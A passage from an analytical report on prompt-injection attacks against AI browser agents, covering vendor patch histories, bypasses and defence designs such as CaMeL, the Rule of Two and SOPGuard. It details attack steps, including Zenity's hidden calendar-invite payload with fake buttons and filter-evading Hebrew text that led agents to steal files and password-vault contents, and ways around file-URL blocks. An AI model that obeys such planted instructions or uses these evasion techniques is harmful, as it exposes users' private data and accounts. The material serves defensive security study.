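A patch can pass a retest without removing the weakness behind the attack. For example, if an attacker takes over an agent with instructions in white text on a white page, the vendor might make the browser drop all white-on-white text. The original attack would then fail on a retest, but the same instructions in pale grey would still work because the model is as likely to follow them as before. Finding out how much a patch covers requires testing variants of the attack.

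The fourth proposed cause is that vendors' patches blocked one attack at a time. This table gives the public history of the main findings. "None recorded" means that neither the researchers nor the vendor described the event in their accounts of the attack, though it may still have happened.

| Attack | Reported | Fix | Retest | Later bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, exploits in the pre-launch audit | April 2025 | Before launch, according to Perplexity | None recorded | A similar attack in July 2025 |
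| Comet, Reddit comment | 25 July 2025 | 27 July, with more work by 13 August | Incomplete on 28 July; apparently patched on 13 August | Attacks of the same kind, found after 20 August |
| Fellou, visible page text | 20 August 2025 | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |
| Comet, CometJacking | 27 and 28 August 2025 | Undated, according to Perplexity | None recorded | None recorded |
| Comet, screenshot | 1 October 2025 | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |
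| Opera Neon, zero-opacity text | 14 October 2025 | 20 October | Original demonstration failed on 21 October | None recorded |
| Comet, local files | 22 October 2025 | 23 January 2026, then 11 February | Bypassed on 27 January; confirmed on 13 February | Another bypass, undated |
| Atlas, omnibox string | No report before publication on 24 October 2025 | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |

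Every bypass in the table concerns Comet.

### Comet after Brave's first report

Perplexity had a fix for the Reddit attack two days after the report. Brave tested it the next day, found it incomplete and sent the company more details. On 13 August, a week before publication, the attack appeared to be patched. Chaikin and Sahib later updated their published post to say that further testing had shown Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated the kind of attack described here", and that Brave had reported the problem again.

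Perplexity's head of communications was more definite, telling reporters that "This vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had worked directly with Brave on the repair, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Both companies' statements can be true if Perplexity meant the Reddit demonstration and Brave meant the wider kind of attack. In that case, the patch blocked one attack but not the wider kind, as we would expect from the fourth cause. Brave didn't publish the variant that still worked, so we can't tell whether rewording the comment was enough to get past the patch or whether the attack needed a new route.

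The pre-launch audit fits the same pattern. Perplexity said it had closed the gaps that Trail of Bits found in April, but by July Brave could again use a page summary to reach the user's Gmail. Perplexity may well have stopped all five of the audit's exploits in the form the testers built. Trail of Bits also advised developers to keep a library of injection techniques and regularly test their products against it. This would catch an old attack that started working again, but a new technique enters the library only after someone finds it.

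In October, Brave got instructions into Comet through a screenshot. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib presented this as a way around filters that clean up text. Perplexity has not explained what its August patch changed, so the attack may have used a gap in that patch or a part of the browser the patch was never meant to cover.

Comet's record looks worse than the others partly because more people kept testing it. Trail of Bits, Brave, LayerX and Zenity all attacked it within about seven months. Researchers won't find a way around even a narrow patch unless they test the browser again after its first fix.

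Narrow patches also don't prove that Perplexity was careless. No vendor knows how to make a model reliably separate a user's request from a page's text, so vendors may be able to do little on the model's side beyond training it against known attacks and filtering those attacks out. The fourth cause is therefore partly a result of the first. But Perplexity could also have restricted the agent's access during a summary, which would have stopped both the audit's exploits and the Reddit attack from reaching Gmail.

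### Opera's one-day fix

Opera's team noticed Brave's report at about 11:30 UTC on 20 October and had a fix in production by 22:17. Five hours later, the researchers confirmed that their proof of concept no longer worked. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib wrote that the flaw "appears to be patched".

Opera called its work a preliminary fix and said it was considering more hardening, for example by better separating the user's prompt from the website's content. That separation would have addressed the first proposed cause. Opera didn't say whether the fix included it or what else the fix changed. The retest would have had the same result if the engineers had only removed transparent text before it reached the model.

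The attack may also have failed in the retest by chance, since Opera could reproduce the original attack in only 10% of its tries. At that rate, ten tries in a row would fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, even with no fix. It would take 29 failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%. Neither company said how many times the researchers ran the attack after the fix. Brave's success rate may have been much higher than Opera's, in which case fewer tries would have been enough.

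The evidence from Neon therefore doesn't show whether the fix removed the weakness, blocked only a single payload or, less plausibly, did nothing. It neither supports nor contradicts the fourth cause.

### Cases without a public retest

Chaikin and Kaul Sahib's timelines for the Fellou flaw and the Comet screenshot flaw list no fix between report and publication. Willison (2025) also remarked that it was unclear from their post whether either vendor had dealt with the problem. They end the post by warning that agentic browsing will remain "inherently dangerous" until all such browsers improve, but that is a judgement about the category, not a test of the two products.

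According to CyberInsider's *Comet AI browser vulnerable to full data exfiltration via malicious URLs*, LayerX reported the CometJacking injection to Perplexity and, a day later, the data theft, and Perplexity dismissed both reports. Perplexity then told TIME that LayerX's report was poorly worded, that LayerX had not answered requests for clarification, and that the company "later identified the issue independently and patched it". If so, Perplexity patched the issue after first saying that the report showed no security impact.

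It gave no date for that patch, and no outsider has described testing it. A good test would have to try links other than the original. Gispan (2025) reported in *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?* that any unrecognised "collection" value worked, so a patch that blocked only the value in LayerX's demonstration would have left an attacker with endless others. Making the user confirm any question that arrived through a link would have covered them all.

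NeuralTrust validated the Atlas omnibox flaw and published it on the same day, so OpenAI had no time to fix it before publication. OpenAI may have fixed it since, but the finding is not evidence of how OpenAI patches flaws.

### PleaseFix

The most detailed repair history is for a flaw in Comet that the security company Zenity reported to Perplexity on 22 October 2025. A calendar invitation could make the browser steal files from the user's computer. Zenity published the attack on 3 March 2026 as part of a group of vulnerabilities it named PleaseFix, after ClickFix, a trick that uses a fake error message to persuade a person to run a harmful command. PleaseFix attacks manipulate the AI agent instead of the user.

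Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes the attack in detail:

1. The user asked Comet to accept a meeting. The invitation began with ordinary details, followed by many blank lines and then the payload, so a person would have had to scroll down to see it.
2. The payload imitated a button, using the kind of label Comet gives to elements on a page. It also copied the format of Comet's internal reminders, which the researchers knew because they had extracted the browser's standing instructions.
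3. The agent followed the false button to the researchers' website and found more instructions there in Hebrew, a language chosen to get past filters. Another button redirected it to the files on the user's computer.
4. The agent searched the folders as part of a supposed game, opened a file of dummy passwords and put the contents into a web address on the researchers' server.

Zenity calls this a zero-click attack, although the user has to ask Comet to handle the invitation. The attack needed nothing else from the user. In one version, Comet showed a warning, but only after the data had gone. When the agent worked in the background, it showed no warning. Zenity's shorter post, *PerplexedBrowser*, treats this as a failure of control, because Comet detected that something was wrong but had no safe way to abandon the task in time. Better detection would have helped only if it came before the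 data was sent and could stop the transfer.

#### The password vault

A second attack began with the same kind of invitation but targeted 1Password, a password manager that had announced a partnership with Perplexity in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*, 1Password's browser extension stays unlocked for up to eight hours by default and automatically signs the user in to 1Password's website. Comet's agent could therefore open the user's vault, reveal the stored passwords and send them to the attacker. In a more severe version, the agent changed the account's password and extracted the email address and secret key, which let the attacker take over the account. Multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, would have prevented the takeover but not the theft of individual passwords.

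Zenity announced that Perplexity had addressed the underlying problem in the browser before publication. To protect the vault, 1Password added options to turn off automatic sign-in and to require confirmation before filling in a password, and Comet let users block the agent from sites they chose. But The Decoder reported that users had to set up all of these protections themselves. In a companion post, also called *PerplexedBrowser*, Zenity Labs wrote that no hard boundary kept a manipulated agent from working inside sensitive sites.

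### Was the block on local files a hard boundary?

Perplexity took a different approach to local files than in its earlier patches. It changed Comet's code so that the agent could not open addresses beginning with "file", which point to files on the user's own computer, though the user still could. It also tightened the requirement that the agent ask for confirmation before sensitive actions. Zenity Labs called this requirement a soft boundary because the model still has to apply it.

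Perplexity delivered the block on 23 January 2026, 93 days after the report. Four days later, Zenity confirmed that the block stopped the original attack but found a way around it. Browsers can display a page's source when a prefix is added to its normal address. The block didn't recognise file addresses with this prefix, so the agent could browse the user's folders again. Perplexity issued another patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed it two days later.

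Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, an undated summary page, mentions a second bypass. The researchers added a suffix resembling a file extension to the address, and the filter let it through. Zenity said it had reported both bypasses to Perplexity. The page doesn't mention a fix for the second one, and it gives much less detail than the account of the first.

Perplexity enforced its block in program code, as a hard boundary requires, so persuading the model could not lift it. The block still failed in some cases because the code compared the spelling of an address with a pattern, and the same file's address can be spelled in more than one way. Filters on outgoing data had the same problem, because an attacker could defeat them with a new encoding.

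A long-established fix in software security is to work out which resource an address leads to before deciding whether to allow access. The browser can then refuse if the resource is a local file. All the spellings of the address lead to the same file, so the check doesn't need to anticipate them. Perplexity hasn't said whether its February patch works this way. If the second bypass came after that patch, it presumably doesn't.

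A correctly placed block would stop Comet's agent from opening local files, whether the payload came from an invitation, a Reddit comment or a screenshot, and however the attacker worded it. No filter on wording can do that. But the block would protect only local files. The agent could still mistake a planted instruction for the user's and open the user's mailbox.

It may also reach the files another way. Many developers run programs that they control through a browser page, at an address that only works on their own computer. According to Zenity, Comet could open such pages, and the researchers used tools running there to gain full control of the computer, including its files. Google and Microsoft tried to keep the agents in Gemini in Chrome and Edge away from these pages, but Zenity said it quickly got around those blocks too. Zenity sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits from the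 conclusion that there is "almost always another way". Still, Perplexity accepted the January bypass and worked on it the same day, so Zenity's account isn't the only evidence in that case.

The file block was a better kind of repair than the August patches, although Perplexity implemented it imperfectly. It was better because an engineer can list the ways of writing a file address, or avoid needing a list, while no one can list all the ways of phrasing a malicious request.

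### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI trained a language model to attack Atlas's agent so that the company could find individual attacks early, according to its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025).

The attacker sends a proposed injection to a simulator, which runs the agent as if it had encountered the text and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. If the agent ignored the injection, the attacker can see from the record where the agent hesitated and revise the text. It can repeat this several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI trained the attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attacks. The company chose this method because serious harm often takes many steps, and the attacker may not learn until the end whether it has succeeded.

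OpenAI said the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, and used strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. In the published example, described earlier, the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI says Atlas's agent is designed to ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as sending an email, but the company's written account of the demonstration doesn't mention such a request.

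OpenAI then used the successful attacks to train a new version of the agent's model to ignore them, and released it to all Atlas users. In response to the attacks, it also made changes outside the model, to monitoring and to the safety instructions in the model's prompt.

This is broader than blocking a single payload. A model trained on thousands of attacks may learn to resist similar ones, and OpenAI's attacker can produce new attacks faster than outside researchers can report them. But the agent's resistance is still learned, and OpenAI can train only against the attacks its attacker finds. The company wrote that prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". It gave no attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much less often the new model follows injections.

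Some later results suggest the improvement had limits. Zenity reported its WhatsApp and Amazon attacks on Atlas in January 2026, a few weeks after the update, though the researchers may have developed them earlier. Zenity also planted false entries in the browser's history, which the agent later read and treated as true. In Atlas, this led the agent to give the attacker access to a private GitHub repository. The page gives no date for that test, so it is unclear which version of the model failed.

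#### When the agent explains itself

OpenAI's attacker could read the private reasoning of Atlas's agent. Researchers at the security company Guardio found that Comet gave outsiders a good deal of similar information. In The Hacker News' *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam* (2026), Guardio's Shaked Chen used the term "agentic blabbering" for the way the browser kept describing what it saw, what it planned to do and what it found suspicious.

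Guardio intercepted the traffic between Comet and the vendor's servers and fed it to a program that rewrote a scam page each time Comet objected. In less than four minutes, Comet stopped objecting and went along with the scam. Guardio used much the same loop as OpenAI, but from the outside and to improve the attack.

Vendors can reduce this leak by sending less of the agent's reasoning to the user's machine. They can't remove it altogether, since an attacker can still see whether the agent clicked.

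### BrowseSafe and the cost of false alarms

Perplexity's broader response was BrowseSafe, a separate model that checks a page for planted instructions before the agent acts on them. A detector like this can check every page, including those no researcher has reported. It also doesn't change the agent's own model, and the vendor can update the detector more often.

Detection is difficult because malicious pages are rare. The following figures are invented for illustration and are not BrowseSafe's. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages. In a million pages, it would catch 90 of the 100 attacks and also flag about 10,000 harmless pages, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms would be real.

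If a browser interrupted its users that often, they would soon learn to ignore the warnings. The vendor could make the detector less sensitive, but that would let more attacks through. It could instead have the detector trigger something less disruptive than a warning, such as withholding the agent's access to other accounts until the task ends. This would be much safer, because a false alarm would only slightly inconvenience the user.

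Detection also depends on how a payload arrives. A detector that scans web pages doesn't check a request in a link's query string, as in CometJacking, and one that checks only a page's code can miss words inside an image. As with any learned defence, an attacker can also test new wording against the detector. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers could defeat most of the published defences it examined by adapting their attacks to each one.

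### What a low success rate is worth

Vendors often can't promise that an attack will fail, so they try to make success rare. Opera is the only vendor that published a success rate for one of the 2025 attacks described here, and its figure was 10%. At that rate, an attacker who makes ten independent tries has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The same formula shows what a vendor gains by reducing the rate.

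| Success rate per try | At least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If an attack is ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs about ten times as many tries. On a popular page, the attacker may only have to wait longer for enough visits.

The tries may not be independent, which could make the chance of success higher or lower than 65%. For example, Opera's attack may have always worked in one browser state and never in any other, and its testers may have been in that state a tenth of the time. Ten tries against a user whose browser stayed in another state would then all fail. The 65% would still apply to one try against each of ten users whose browsers were in unrelated states.

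Attackers who practise can succeed much more often than the table suggests. Zenity Labs set up its own attacker and victim accounts and revised the calendar invitation until it worked reliably against many ordinary requests. A real attacker could do the same, then send the target the finished invitation once. The Hacker News reported the same danger from Guardio's work, in which a page refined against one AI browser works on everyone who uses that browser. An attack's success rate in a vendor's test of a fixed payload may therefore be far below the rate the victim faces. Zenity pointed out that practice leaves traces, so a vendor that watches for many similar failed injections from one account may catch the attacker before the invitation is ready.

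The more recent 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, also measure how well a carefully worded attack can work, though in them the user had already opened the private data. Atlas's leak rate was 66%, at which an attacker who made two independent tries would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

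## Can a browser agent be designed without these weaknesses?

Filters and retraining make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction. Other designs limit what the agent can do if it follows one, or keep planted text away from the part of the agent that chooses actions. One attack and one legitimate task are enough to compare these approaches.

In the attack, the user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page tells the agent to fetch the user's email address from an account page and send it out:

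1. The agent reads the page.
2. The model takes the planted text for an instruction.
3. The browser opens the account page with the user's cookie.
4. The agent reads the email address.
5. The agent enters the address in a form on the attacker's page and submits it.

A user might ask the agent to find an order number in their email and enter it in a shop's returns form. Like the attack, this task requires the agent to read private data on one site and write it on another, so a blanket ban on this flow would block both.

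### Brave's four recommendations

Chaikin and Sahib followed their August 2025 account of the Comet attack with four changes that they thought could have prevented it.

Chaikin and Sahib recommended that the browser separate the user's request from the page's content when it sends both to the model, and always treat the page as untrusted. This would address the mixing of instructions at step 2. But they didn't expect the separation to be enough, because the model's output could still be unsafe once the model had received both.

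They therefore wanted an independent check of each proposed action against the user's request. Summarising an article doesn't require opening an account page, so a good check would stop the attack at step 3. They also wanted the user to confirm sensitive actions such as sending an email, and said that an agent should never click past a warning about an insecure connection.

Finally, they wanted agentic browsing kept separate from ordinary browsing, with as few permissions as possible, so that nobody could start it by accident. The post reports no tests of these four strategies. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page on his website, Kaul Sahib wrote that OpenAI had implemented several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas, but he didn't list which. Atlas's logged-out mode comes close to the separation Brave asked for.

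#### A separate profile for the agent

A browser can enforce that separation by giving the agent its own profile, with its own cookies and storage. In the attack, the browser would still open the account page at step 3, but the site would show a login form. This hard boundary addresses the agent's use of logged-in sessions.

Trail of Bits similarly recommended running an agent's tools in a separate browser instance or a small sandboxed one, so that they could neither reuse the user's cookies nor set new ones. This separation would also keep a silent login to an attacker's account from affecting the user's normal browsing.

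The errand fails in such a profile until the user logs in to their email there. Trail of Bits accepts that this removes much of the convenience that makes agentic browsers attractive. If the login persists, the mailbox remains at risk. Deleting the profile's cookies after each task would help, but the user would have to log in again every time.

Trail of Bits also suggested replacing broad tools with narrow ones, such as a tool that works only with Gmail. An agent summarising an article wouldn't need the Gmail tool. But a browser would need dozens of these tools, and they wouldn't cover an unfamiliar shopping site.

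### Chrome's checks around the model

In December 2025 Google published the design of the agent in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls the model that plans the agent's actions inherently vulnerable because it reads web content. Google therefore put several checks between that model and the browser.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects each action the planner proposes. It receives the user's goal and metadata about the action, but no unfiltered web content, so a page can't pass instructions to it directly. If it rejects an action, the planner gets feedback and tries again, and after repeated failures the planner can return control to the user.

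Chrome's design also limits which sites the agent may use, by keeping two lists of origins for each task. The agent may read pages from "read-only" origins, and may also click and type on "read-writable" ones. When the planner tries to open a site on neither list, a variant of the critic decides whether the site is relevant to the task. The browser doesn't send the model embedded frames from unlisted origins, so a malicious advertisement on a webmail page would not reach the agent.

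In the summary attack, the account site isn't on either list, and the critic should refuse to add it at step 3. If the critic added it anyway, the lists could still help at step 5. A page that the user only wants summarised can be read-only, so the agent couldn't type the address into it. The agent also couldn't easily put the address in a link, because ordinary code restricts the URLs the model writes to known public ones.

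This design suits the errand well. The agent has read-only access to the mailbox and read-write access to the shop, so it can copy the order number from the email into the form, but nothing on the shop's page can make it send an email.

The browser's code enforces the lists, but a model decides what goes on them. That model has a simpler job than the planner and doesn't see the page, so it should be harder to deceive, but it can still misjudge which sites a task needs. Parker doesn't specify what the metadata includes. The critic can't tell an order number from a login code unless it sees the text the agent is about to type, but an attacker may be able to influence that text.

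Google's first version tracked only the read-writable list, so it was also simpler than the full design. This may be why the agent in Chrome could read a frame from another site, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner found about two months later. Parker gives no attack success rates, though Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a serious breach. Google Cloud promises customers that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly". Parker makes a more defensible claim, that the layers together make attacks difficult and costly.

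### A planner that never reads the page

Chrome's planner reads untrusted pages, and other components check its decisions. In the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, the planner is a privileged model that sees only the user's request. A separate, quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, builds on this pattern. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program before anything untrusted arrives. For the errand, the plan might look like this:

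```
message = find_email(sender="shop")
number  = quarantined_model("Extract the order number", message)
fill_form("shop returns page", number)
```

Ordinary code runs the program and calls the quarantined model like a function. The code stores that model's output in the variable `number`, and the privileged model never reads it.

The plan for the summary is only to have the quarantined model read the page and then to display the result. The planted text can make the summary false, but even if it completely deceives the quarantined model, it can't add a visit to the account page, so the attack ends at step 2.

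An attacker can still change the data in a legitimate plan. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a plan that reads a work channel, extracts Bob's email address and sends him a message. Someone who can post in the channel could get the quarantined model to return a different address. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its source and who may read it, and checks the tags before each tool call.

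The checks can also stop harmless work. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample rules forbids direct messages to a recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. That rule would reject the plan for Bob even without an attack, because his address came from the channel.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and completed about as many tasks as before. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with a sandbox that permits email in general. An attacker can still use an injected instruction to send private data out of such a sandbox in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL checks each message and where its contents came from.

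#### From tools to clicks

AgentDojo's tools have fixed meanings, such as "send this email to this person". A browser agent clicks on points on a screen, and a click at the same point might close a cookie banner on one page and delete a file on another. The planner also has no access to the screen, so it has to predict what may appear there.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the approach could still work. The planner writes a program with a branch for each situation it expects, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. While the program runs, a quarantined model looks at the screen and answers yes-or-no questions that determine which branch runs next. The average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches in AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan never ran.

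This protection made the agent much less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 automatically graded tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, without it. The protected agent solved 31 of those tasks on the first attempt and 62 when it had five attempts. Foerster and colleagues' report that the agent retains "57%" of performance is based on the five-attempt result, which is achievable only if something can pick out the successful attempt. The protected agent used only 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected one. A variant that calls the planner again at every step, still without showing it the screen, used 29.6 times as many.

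The attacker also keeps some influence through the answers about the screen. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The plan includes a step for closing such banners, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site without leaving its plan. A defence that compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code caught simple advertisements but missed a version that imitated the banner in the code too.

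These tests left out CaMeL's tags and rules, because a "click" action contains nothing for a rule to check. A browser might get around this by checking the web request that the click produces, which names a site and often an operation. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser-level sandbox that restricts the agent's authority, and Foerster and colleagues consider its rules on web requests a natural fit for browser agents.

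### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published ten days after Atlas launched, doesn't require a new kind of model or browser. It lists three properties:

- [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may have at most two of these in one session. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise it. This rule resembles Willison's trifecta, but [C] also includes changes such as purchases, which can do harm even if no data is stolen.

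An agent in a logged-in browser has all three. A summary needs neither [B] nor [C], so the vendor could remove [B] by withholding the user's sessions, which would stop the attack at step 3, or remove [C], which would stop it at step 5. The errand needs all three, so under the rule it has to wait for a person's approval.

Meta allows an agent to change which two properties it has during a session. For example, it might research on the open web with [A] and [C], then lose the ability to communicate before it opens private systems. This doesn't help with the errand, which needs the private data first and the communication afterwards. The user could safely let one session find the order number, then start a new session with only that number and the shop's form, but they would have to copy the number across themselves.

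#### When to take the tools away

The order of these changes matters. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies agents that fix a plan before reading anything untrusted. It compares each agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan under the same controls but never obeys planted text. The paper considers the real agent secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the imaginary one.

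This definition permits disclosures the user intended. If a user lets an agent send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker who gets the calendar through planted text gains nothing new, because a meeting request would have worked too. If the planted text also makes the agent reveal a password reset code, that is a leak, because no genuine request would have produced it.

Dongol proves that an agent with a fixed plan meets this standard if, at the first untrusted read, ordinary code permanently removes every tool an injection could call. The proof covers injections that make a single call, and attackers who see the content and order of messages but not their timing. An agent that loses these tools only after reading both the page and a secret can leak the secret before it loses them. Removing them between the two reads isn't enough either, because the agent may already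 remember private data.

An agent can easily summarise a page this way, following a fixed plan to read, summarise and display. The proof doesn't apply to an agent whose model chooses every action as it goes, which is how browser agents usually carry out longer tasks. Dongol also points out that a control that blocks everything would pass his test, so someone has to check separately that the agent still does its job.

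### A same-origin policy for the agent

In January 2026 Trail of Bits proposed extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of the origins whose content has entered the conversation. The agent could send requests anywhere if the list was empty, only to the listed origin if there was one, and nowhere if there were two or more.

Ordinary code can enforce all of this. In the summary attack, the list already contains the attacker's page, so the browser refuses to open the account page at step 3. But the browser also refuses to open the shop once the agent has read the user's email, so the agent can't finish the errand. It also doesn't prevent theft within a single site, as in Trail of Bits' Instagram attack.

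Wang and colleagues looked for a rule that would still let the agent complete the user's task. They first used a benchmark called SOPBench to measure how often agents move data between origins.

#### What the benchmark measured

Most pages in SOPBench are fictional, generated by GPT-5.4, and contain no real personal data. In each attack test, the agent handles private data on one site, then encounters a planted request for that data on another. The researchers had to test Comet and Atlas by hand, but they ran three open-source agents 100 times per pair of sites.

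The results depended heavily on the second site. The open-source browser BrowserOS, running GPT-5.4, leaked data in 3% to 42% of runs when that site imitated Reddit, depending on the kind of private page. When that site imitated Google Forms, the range was 81% to 100%. A form's owner controls everything on the page, and the agent's task is to fill in boxes, so a request for one more piece of information probably looks normal.

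Wang and colleagues wrote these payloads by hand, then had a second model rewrite them repeatedly based on the agent's responses. For one agent and one pair of sites, this raised the leak rate from 42% to 84%.

The researchers also tested for leaks without an attacker. The user asked BrowserOS to summarise a whole page and write the summary in a text box on it, but the page included a frame from another site that contained private data. BrowserOS copied that data into the box in every run. This was what the user had asked for, though the user might not have realised that the frame came from another site. The researchers saw no such leaks when the private page and the second page were separate and neither contained planted text.

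#### How SOPGuard works

Their defence, SOPGuard, attaches an origin label to everything the agent reads and checks the labels when the agent writes:

1. When the agent reads a page *w*, the browser stores the content with the page's origin, o(w), as its label.
2. When the model produces something new from that content, the new item inherits the labels of everything it used. If J is the set of earlier items used and Oⱼ the labels of item *j*, the new item's labels are O = ⋃ⱼ∈J Oⱼ. An average of figures from two banks therefore has both banks' labels.
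3. When the agent is about to write text on a page, the browser compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, the browser pauses and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

Finding J, the earlier items that a new item depends on, is difficult. SOPGuard prompts the agent's own model to identify which earlier items it used. If the browser instead assumed that every new item depends on everything the agent has read, a user who had opened their email once would get a warning for each search they made on a shopping site.

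To test these answers, the researchers compared the model's labels with correct labels worked out by people. The score was the number of origins in both labels divided by the number in either. If the correct label is the mailbox and the model answers "mailbox and shop", the score is one half. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 with data from up to ten origins. GPT-5.4-mini scored lower, so the method may not suit weaker models.

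#### Effect on attacks and ordinary tasks

In BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced the rate of violations to zero, with and without an attacker. On three general benchmarks, the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The largest drop in any average score was from 0.220 to 0.212, and none of the differences were statistically significant over five runs. Tasks took between 2.07% and 5.79% longer, and the extra questions to the model raised running costs.

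The researchers don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so the finding of zero violations shows that the browser asked for approval, not that people would have answered correctly. The utility tests measured completed tasks and time, but not how often a person would have to answer a warning during a normal day. Labels also distinguish between hosts, so a shop that takes payment at a different address from its catalogue could trigger a warning.

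Wang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own defence, using planted text meant to convince the model that the stolen data came from the attacker's page. Hand-written attempts hardly worked, and automatically refined ones succeeded slightly more often but took many more tries. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. Detectors, an alternative defence, did much worse. Perplexity's BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of the pages with planted text, depending on the site, and flagged 7% to 39% of the clean ones.

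SOPGuard would let the summary attack reach the account page and read the email address, then interrupt it at step 5. SOPBench didn't test this exact attack, because its agents had already read the private data during an earlier task. SOPGuard would still label the email address in the same way. The benchmark checked only for data written on a page, so it doesn't show whether SOPGuard would catch data that leaves in a web address. SOPGuard isn't meant to stop a leak within one site, or a purchase that transfers no private data.

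### What a confirmation has to show

Several of these designs end with a question to the user. Whether that protects anyone depends on how the browser asks it.

Requests for confirmation must reach a person. In Hossen's tests, the service had a consent page, and the agent itself clicked the approval. An agent handles a website's confirmation page like any other page with a button, so the browser has to display its own question somewhere the agent can't click.

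The approval must also cover one exact action. Dongol describes an agent that asks its user, Alice, to approve each reply, but treats her approval as permission to send any one message. Planted text can make the agent use that permission to send her private data before it sends the reply she approved. If the approval covers only the exact text, the browser blocks any other message. A small leak remains, because an attacker who can time the replies may learn whether the secret matched the approved text.

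The browser also has to recognise which actions need approval. Chrome needs the user's approval before the agent opens certain banking and medical sites. It identifies these sites from a fixed list, so the check works regardless of the model's output. Chrome also needs approval before the agent signs in with a saved password. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause". Such actions can look different on every site, and no list covers them all.

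Even a well-designed approval prompt can fail if the user clicks "approve" without reading it, a weakness Meta acknowledges in its own rule. The summary attack is relatively easy for a user to catch, because someone who asked only for a summary has a clear reason to refuse to send their email address to an unfamiliar site.

### Telling the attack from the errand

| Design | Where the summary attack stops | The order-number errand |
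|---|---|---|
| Separating page text from the request | Step 2, if the model respects the separation | Works |
| Separate profile | Step 3, at a login page | Fails until the user logs in |
| Chrome's critic and site lists | Step 3, if the critic judges correctly | Works |
| Dual-model pattern with CaMeL | Step 2 | Works if the plan fits the form and the rules allow the transfer |
| Rule of Two | Step 3 or 5, depending on the property removed | Needs supervision |
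| Trail of Bits' origin list | Step 3 | Blocked |
| SOPGuard | Step 5, if the user refuses | Works after approval |
| Confirmation before sending data | Step 5, if the user refuses | Works after approval |

The user asked for the errand but not the attack. Chrome's critic and CaMeL's planner both start from the user's request, so they can distinguish the two without interrupting anyone. The separate profile, the Rule of Two and the two origin-based policies depend only on access or the movement of data, so they either block both the attack and the errand or leave the decision to a person.

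The distinction is harder to make when the attack fits the task the user assigned. Suppose a user asks the agent to read a shop's email and fill in a returns form. A criminal sends an email that appears to come from the shop, with a link to a fake returns page that asks for an order number and a login code. SOPGuard would show the same kind of warning as it would for a genuine return, and Chrome's critic would have to determine whether the linked site belongs to the shop.

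A CaMeL plan could require the quarantined model to return an eight-digit order number, and ordinary software would then reject a six-digit login code. The plan could also block the agent from filling in any form whose web address came from an email. But real shops also email links to their returns pages, so the user would have to provide the shop's web address.

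## Were agentic browsers insecure by design?

People use "insecure by design" to make at least three claims about these browsers, each of which needs different evidence: that nobody could build a secure agentic browser, that vendors released an architecture they knew was flawed, and that the default settings exposed users.

| Claim | What would establish it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
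| No secure version is possible | An argument that planted text can cause serious harm in any agent that reads the web and uses accounts, whatever code surrounds the model | An agent that does useful work while ordinary code prevents the harm |
| The released architecture had a known flaw | Evidence that the vendor knew before release and had a workable alternative | A new kind of flaw, or a slip in one piece of code |
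| The defaults exposed users | An attack that works on a fresh installation and fails under a stricter setting | An attack that works only after the user loosens a setting |

One of these claims can be true of a browser even if the others are false. For example, a vendor might choose strict defaults and still have no fix for the underlying flaw.

### Could anyone build a secure one?

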